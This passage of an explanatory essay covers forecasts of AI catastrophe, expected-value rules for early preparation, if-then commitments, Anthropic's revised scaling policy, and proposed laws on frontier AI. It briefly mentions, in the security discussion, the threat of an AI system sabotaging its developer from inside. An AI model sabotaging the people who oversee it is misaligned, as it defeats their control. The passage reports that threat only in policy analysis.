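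Sceptics who forecast consistently must expect most changes in their forecasts to be small, so small changes don't by themselves show stubbornness. A person's forecast today has to equal the probability-weighted average of the forecasts they might hold later. Someone at 0.1 percent therefore can't consistently expect more than a 10 percent chance of ending up above 1 percent, because a 10 percent chance of a 1 percent forecast already accounts for the whole 0.1 percent. The same reasoning limited the virology condition to 20 percent. The sceptics' forecasts can still change a lot if something they consider very unlikely happens. For example, the median sceptic's forecast would rise tenfold if METR's finding came in.

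By the end of the project, the concerned group's median had fallen from 25 to 20 percent and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they still disagreed. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts did so because of how governments and the public had responded to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, which was unrelated to the sceptics' arguments.

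That explanation poses a problem for the method, because concerned participants had often said in advance that particular AI policies would make little difference to their forecasts. Yet some changed their forecasts substantially when policymakers started to pay attention. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that these changes seem inconsistent with the earlier answers.

Another question gives more reason for caution. Participants had to suppose that AI would cause two disasters within a few years of each other, the second much worse than the first. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe after such disasters was 37 percent when its members spent about ten minutes on the question, but 17 percent when they spent about an hour on nearly the same question. Supposing the disasters had raised the group's estimate of the risk in the first case and lowered it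 in the second. Disasters might show that AI is more dangerous than people thought, but they might also frighten governments into acting in time. Answers to the longer question ranged from 6 to 90 percent, so the group did not agree on what the disasters would mean.

In the conditional trees study, experts thought a different warning, in which AI systems deprive many people of money, movement or the vote, would make extinction more likely. In a reply to a reader, the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that people might respond less effectively to that kind of harm than to mass deaths. It also noted that only four to six experts had answered each question in the tree, too few to conclude much from any one figure.

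The date mattered more to the disagreement than any of the signs. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years, and included large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction, the median probability was 40 percent for the concerned group and 30 percent for the sceptics. Some of that agreement comes from the broader list of bad outcomes, but the groups also had very different timetables. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. If both groups had said only that powerful AI would eventually be dangerous, they would have seemed to agree.

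### A sign that has already appeared

Most of the signs, including METR's finding and the superforecasters' change of mind, have until 2030 to appear. Another sign was that AI would supply the key parts of a solution to a famous open mathematics problem, from a list that included the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 meets that description, more than three years before the deadline. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours.

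The sceptics had given this sign a 20 percent chance and the concerned group 10 percent, so the result favours the sceptics by two to one. A single question is only slight evidence, but if worrying about AI simply meant expecting faster progress, one might expect the concerned group to have given the higher figure.

Neither group thought the sign would matter much. In 2023, the sceptics' median forecast of catastrophe was 0.12 percent if AI solved such a problem and 0.10 percent if it didn't. The concerned group's was 20 percent if it did and 23.75 percent if it didn't. They had spent only about ten minutes on the question, and might answer differently now that they have seen how quickly AI solved one. But anyone who presents the solution as proof that the concerned group was right about extinction is claiming more than either group's forecasts support.

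## Deciding what to do on the strength of an "if"

People who disagree about how likely a condition is may still have to decide whether to prepare for it, often before anyone can score the forecasts. Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, who on average gave rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 a 14 percent probability. Even at that probability, it could be worth preparing for.

### When an unlikely condition justifies action

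Let C be the cost of preparing early, and L the loss that early preparation would avoid if the condition (A) holds. Preparing early makes sense if

P(A) × L > C.

Suppose a government can spend $1 billion to set up a scheme for people who lose their jobs to AI. If AI progress is rapid, having the scheme ready avoids a loss of $20 billion. Otherwise, it is useless. Using the economists' 14 percent probability of rapid progress, the expected benefit is 0.14 × $20 billion = $2.8 billion, nearly three times the cost. The break-even probability is the cost divided by the avoided loss (C/L), which here is 1/20, or 5 percent.

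People who disagree about the probability can still agree on what to do if they all put it on the same side of the break-even point. About three quarters of the economists gave rapid progress a probability above 6.7 percent, so on these figures those economists could all support the scheme, even if some put the probability at 10 percent and others at 30.

L is easy to overstate because it covers only the loss that preparation would prevent. If rapid progress would cause society a loss of 100 and the scheme would prevent a fifth of that, L is 20. Someone who used 100 would put the break-even point at 1 percent and prepare too readily. L also has to be the effect of preparing, without the confounding that makes conditional forecasts a poor guide to what an action would do. The cost, C, should include whatever else the same money and people could have achieved. Nordmann's point about scarce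 ethical concern applies here.

The rule becomes less reliable as the stakes grow. The decision about the scheme would stay the same even if the 14 percent figure were almost 2.8 times too high. But if L were 100,000, the break-even point would be one in 100,000. Nobody can tell a chance of one in 100,000 from one in a million for an event that has never happened, so the decision would depend on a guess.

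### Waiting for a sign

The government could also wait and set up the scheme only if it sees rapid progress coming. It would then pay for the scheme only in the futures that need it, but it might see the sign too late. Let d be the chance that, if progress is going to be rapid, a clear sign comes with enough time left to prepare. The expected cost of waiting is

P(A) × (d × C + (1 − d) × L).

The table gives the expected cost of each choice, including any loss that the government fails to avoid.

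| | P(A) = 14% | P(A) = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Never prepare | 2.8 | 10 |
| Prepare now | 1 | 1 |
| Wait, sign always comes in time | 0.14 | 0.5 |
| Wait, sign comes in time 80% of the time | 0.67 | 2.4 |
| Wait, sign comes in time 50% of the time | 1.47 | 5.25 |

If the probability of rapid progress is 14 percent, waiting is the better choice when the sign comes in time in at least 68 percent of cases. At 50 percent, the sign has to come in time in 95 percent of cases. So someone who thinks rapid progress is likely needs a much more reliable sign to justify waiting. False alarms make waiting slightly worse. If one occurred in a tenth of the futures without rapid progress, it would add 0.09 to the figures in the first column.

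AI capabilities may arrive with little warning. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts when AI would match specialists on a virology test, most said after 2030, but it did so within months. Preparation can also be slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. AI improves much faster. He writes that four years ago it could barely write a sensible line of code, and that it now does most of the programming at the leading AI companies.

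One answer is to do the slow part of the work now and leave the rest until the sign appears. The government could pass the law and build the payment system for 0.2, then spend the other 0.8 only if it needs the scheme. If that head start raised the chance of being ready in time from 50 to 90 percent, the expected cost would be

0.2 + 0.14 × (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 20) = 0.58.

That is less than the cost of doing everything now (1) and much less than the cost of doing nothing until the sign comes (1.47).

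### Steps that help in every scenario

Some steps are worth taking however fast AI improves. Suppose a retraining programme also costs 1 but brings a benefit of 4 whether progress is slow, moderate or rapid. Its net benefit is 3, compared with an expected 1.8 for the job-loss scheme at the economists' 14 percent. A government that could afford only one should choose the scheme only if it puts the chance of rapid progress above 20 percent, where the scheme's expected benefit (0.2 × 20 = 4) equals the programme's. A quarter of the economists gave 20 percent or more, so most of them should prefer the retraining. Both are worth doing if there is money for them.

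In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Karnofsky (2024) expects that keeping a model's weights secure will help even against dangers nobody has thought of yet, because it already helps against many known ones. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model and remove its safeguards.

Security helps against some dangers more than others, though. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025 to exclude sophisticated insiders. One reason, according to the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), was that some of the dangers it worried about, such as an AI system sabotaging the company from inside, generally don't involve stolen weights. Anyone who calls a step useful in every scenario should check it against each one.

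### Acting without agreeing on the probability

An *if-then commitment* is a promise to take a stated protective step if AI reaches a stated capability. Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 and works through a three-part example in his 2024 paper, where he discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president.

- **The capability that triggers action**, which he calls a tripwire. Here it is the ability to advise someone without relevant expertise well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps over 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon.
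- **The test.** The ideal experiment would give novices an AI model and see whether they succeeded, which is obviously out of the question. Researchers can have novices try harmless tasks of similar difficulty, or they can simply quiz the model on chemistry and biology.
- **The required response.** The developer may release the model only if determined users would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights. A developer that can't manage this should not release or even keep the model, which probably means pausing development as the tripwire approaches.

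The quiz is much cheaper than the laboratory work, but it is mainly useful for ruling out models that can't answer the questions, since they are unlikely to be good advisers. A model that can answer them might still be useless to a novice at a bench. Testers can also underestimate a model by prompting it badly, or overestimate it because it memorised the answers. Karnofsky therefore suggests leaving a buffer, so that the response starts when tests show that the tripwire is near.

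In the terms of the previous calculation, an if-then commitment is a public promise to wait for a sign, with tests to look for it, so people who disagree about the odds can both accept one. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of reaching the tripwire at 1 percent and a worried person puts it at 50 percent. As before, the safeguards cost 1 and avoid a loss of 20. The tests cost 0.05.

| Expected cost | Sceptic (1%) | Worried person (50%) |
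|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 10 |
| Install the safeguards now | 1 | 1 |
| Commitment, tests always warn in time | 0.06 | 0.55 |
| Commitment, tests warn in time 80% of the time | 0.10 | 2.45 |

The sceptic would rather do nothing than install the safeguards now, while the worried person would rather install them. If the tests always give warning in time, the best choice for both is a commitment to install the safeguards once a test shows danger. The sceptic expects to pay for little more than the tests, and the worried person expects the safeguards to be in place when they are needed.

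The agreement ends in the last row, because if the tests miss one case in five, the worried person should want the safeguards now. Karnofsky concedes something close to this when he writes that testers will probably never be able to entirely rule out a model having a dangerous ability, and that the framework is unlikely to be cautious enough for people who think the risks are huge and imminent.

He listed several other limits. The science was very new in 2024, and he warned that many of the tests could look ill-conceived after another year or two. It is hard to know in advance which risks will matter, or whether a given risk outweighs the benefits of the technology. Commitments suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents, which people may handle better by noticing and reacting to them. Voluntary promises won't stop companies from racing towards large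 profits, so he thought the framework would eventually need regulation and probably international agreement.

Until then, a careful company might hold back while a careless one continued. Karnofsky suggested an "escape clause" that would let a company set its commitments aside if a rival that has made none is close to building more capable models.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The policy specified the safeguards each level of capability would require. If the company couldn't put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment.

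The promise had an escape clause from the start, though at first it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the clause so that it could also lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund point out that this made all the commitments conditional in principle, but the clause was in a footnote, and many people took the promise to pause as binding. They fault Anthropic for not correcting that impression.

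Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. Anthropic's main stated reason is a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what all the leading developers do, so if one paused while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

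Williams and Freund report a second reason. Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because it would then have had to take very expensive measures or even pause. Any if-then commitment can have this problem, because a more expensive response gives a company's staff more reason to conclude that nothing has triggered it.

Several things replaced the promise:

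- Anthropic keeps its existing protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons, whatever other companies do.
- Stricter measures, such as security that could stop a foreign government from stealing the weights, are now recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following them alone.
- A public roadmap sets safety goals. Anthropic will grade itself on them, but they are "not hard commitments".
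- Every three to six months, a Risk Report explains how dangerous the company thinks its models are and why it is going ahead. The reports also cover models used only inside the company if these pose significant extra risks.

A short appendix contains new if-then commitments. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead in building a "highly capable" model, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them. Both conditions depend on what is happening inside other companies, and Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell whether either holds. The old promise depended on what Anthropic's own models could do, which the company could at least test.

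Williams and Freund first reacted to the new policy "rather negative[ly]" and became more positive as they studied it. They still think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have been a credible warning, and that a report in which Anthropic says the risk is too high but defends going ahead won't get the same reaction. Other companies may weaken their own promises without becoming more transparent. Anthropic also still largely reviews its own work, since the policy requires outside review only when a report on a highly capable model has significant redactions.

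In the end, Williams and Freund prefer the change to the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and used the escape clause, which would have tempted the company to argue that its contribution to the risk was small. They never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. If they were right, the old policy gave readers a misleading forecast of the company's behaviour, and the new one is more honest. But being honest about a weak commitment doesn't by itself make anyone safer. They suggest less demanding promises that Anthropic could have made regardless of its rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability.

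Nine months later Anthropic slowed down anyway. Lotz reports that the company delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment work, and that no security incident prompted the delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. They show that a company in a race will sometimes accept a delay of weeks when no rule requires it, though a pause under the old policy could have lasted much longer.

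### Why such promises are hard to keep

Triggers are often ambiguous even when they contain a number. Version 3.0 counts a model as "highly capable" if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. METR's November 2026 estimates for Anthropic imply that AI alone had raised the company's pace to about 1.8 times the historical rate, just short of the threshold. But METR gave a wide range, and its historical rate may not match the policy's baseline. People could disagree in good faith about whether the same estimate puts Anthropic over the threshold, and the policy leaves that decision to Anthropic.

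Companies release new models faster than good tests can be finished. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it turned on stronger protections because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for weapons advice. The randomised trial of novices described in the previous section used models from that summer and later found no benefit from AI. By then companies had released better models, to which the result may not apply. More frequent testing isn't a complete solution. In October 2024 Anthropic extended one of the maximum intervals between its full evaluations from three months to six, because testing so often had left its teams too little time to improve the tests.

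Rivals who made no promise are the hardest problem. Suppose four similar companies each add one percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe. If one pauses, the risk falls from 4 to 3 percent at best, and the company may lose its business. If all four pause, the risk disappears. Each company can therefore truthfully say that its own pause would achieve little, and all four can carry on for that reason. Pausing alone could still matter, because it might persuade a government to stop the others.

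The company can also rewrite its promise. Some of Anthropic's earlier revisions added thresholds, but others loosened requirements, and Anthropic gave reasons for each. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that if Anthropic ever came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely, "we would stop". That is also an if-then commitment, but it includes no test for whether the condition is met, and only Anthropic can make that judgment.

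An outsider should therefore treat an if-then commitment as a conditional forecast of what a company will do, and estimate how likely the company is to keep it. Suppose the tests would give warning in time in 90 percent of the cases that matter, and the company would then keep its commitment 70 percent of the time. The safeguards would be in place in time in 0.9 × 0.7, or 63 percent, of those cases. For a condition with a 14 percent chance, waiting was worthwhile only if that figure was above 68 percent, so on these figures it would be better to pay for the safeguards now.

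### Putting the conditions into law

A law could bind the rivals and stop companies from rewriting their promises. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing of advanced models and said stricter rules might be needed if AI became more of a threat. By September he had decided this was no longer enough, and he called for AI to be slowed down, citing, among other things, how much faster it had been advancing since about the summer. He had never said publicly how much faster it would have to get, so nobody else could have told when his condition was met.

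His November outline for a law is more specific. By Parekh's summary, it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government or licensed testers could block releases and even training. Two of the proposals are conditionals in their own right:

- If a model is significantly more capable than its predecessors, the company has to wait before using it to improve the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
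- If a model reaches certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security, the company may not train or deploy it.

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Amodei: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." Another good argument for passing conditional laws early is that legislatures are slow, so they can't safely wait for a clear sign of danger before they start writing rules. If AI never reaches the threshold set in the law, the strictest rules never apply.

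The waiting period is the more interesting of the two conditionals because a large gain in capability triggers it, so nobody has to detect a danger first. The time can be used to find out whether the model is dangerous. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period for itself, but that is too short for a study like the trial of novices, which gave participants eight weeks in the laboratory. Sixty to 90 days would leave enough time for the laboratory work, but hardly any for recruiting participants and analysing the results.

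A national law still wouldn't bind foreign rivals. According to Parekh, Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If each 90-day wait set American companies back by the full 90 days and Chinese developers didn't wait, two waits could use up a six-month lead. This is why Amodei wants coordination with China and tighter export controls.

A law also needs clear terms and a capable tester. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses an earlier framework that would require a federal agency to evaluate models before release. The agency couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline, so the requirement would be only as strong as the agency's staffing. Amodei's testers could block a release, but they would need enough staff too. Suppose a law raised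 the chance that companies respond to a warning from 70 to 95 percent. If tests gave a timely warning 90 percent of the time, companies would respond in time in 86 percent of cases. If government testers were slower and gave a timely warning only 70 percent of the time, that figure would fall to 67 percent, barely above the 63 percent under the voluntary promise.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to keep out competitors. In the post that VandeHei and Allen quote, he argues that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. A rule limited to frontier models would spare most of those. It would still burden a newcomer trying to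 catch up with Anthropic, and a company that proposes expensive rules for its own market deserves some suspicion. It would also exempt the small models that worry safety advocates because anyone can download them and strip their safeguards.

Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on government approval. Strict European liability rules start to apply on 9 December 2026. Liability doesn't require anyone to define a dangerous capability in advance or test for it, because courts act on harm that has already happened. That suits the gradual harms that Karnofsky thought if-then commitments handled badly. Liability works less well for catastrophes, because a company can't pay for more damage than it is worth, so it has too little reason to prevent the largest losses.

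By early December 2026, eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, Congress had passed no new law. The leading companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves.
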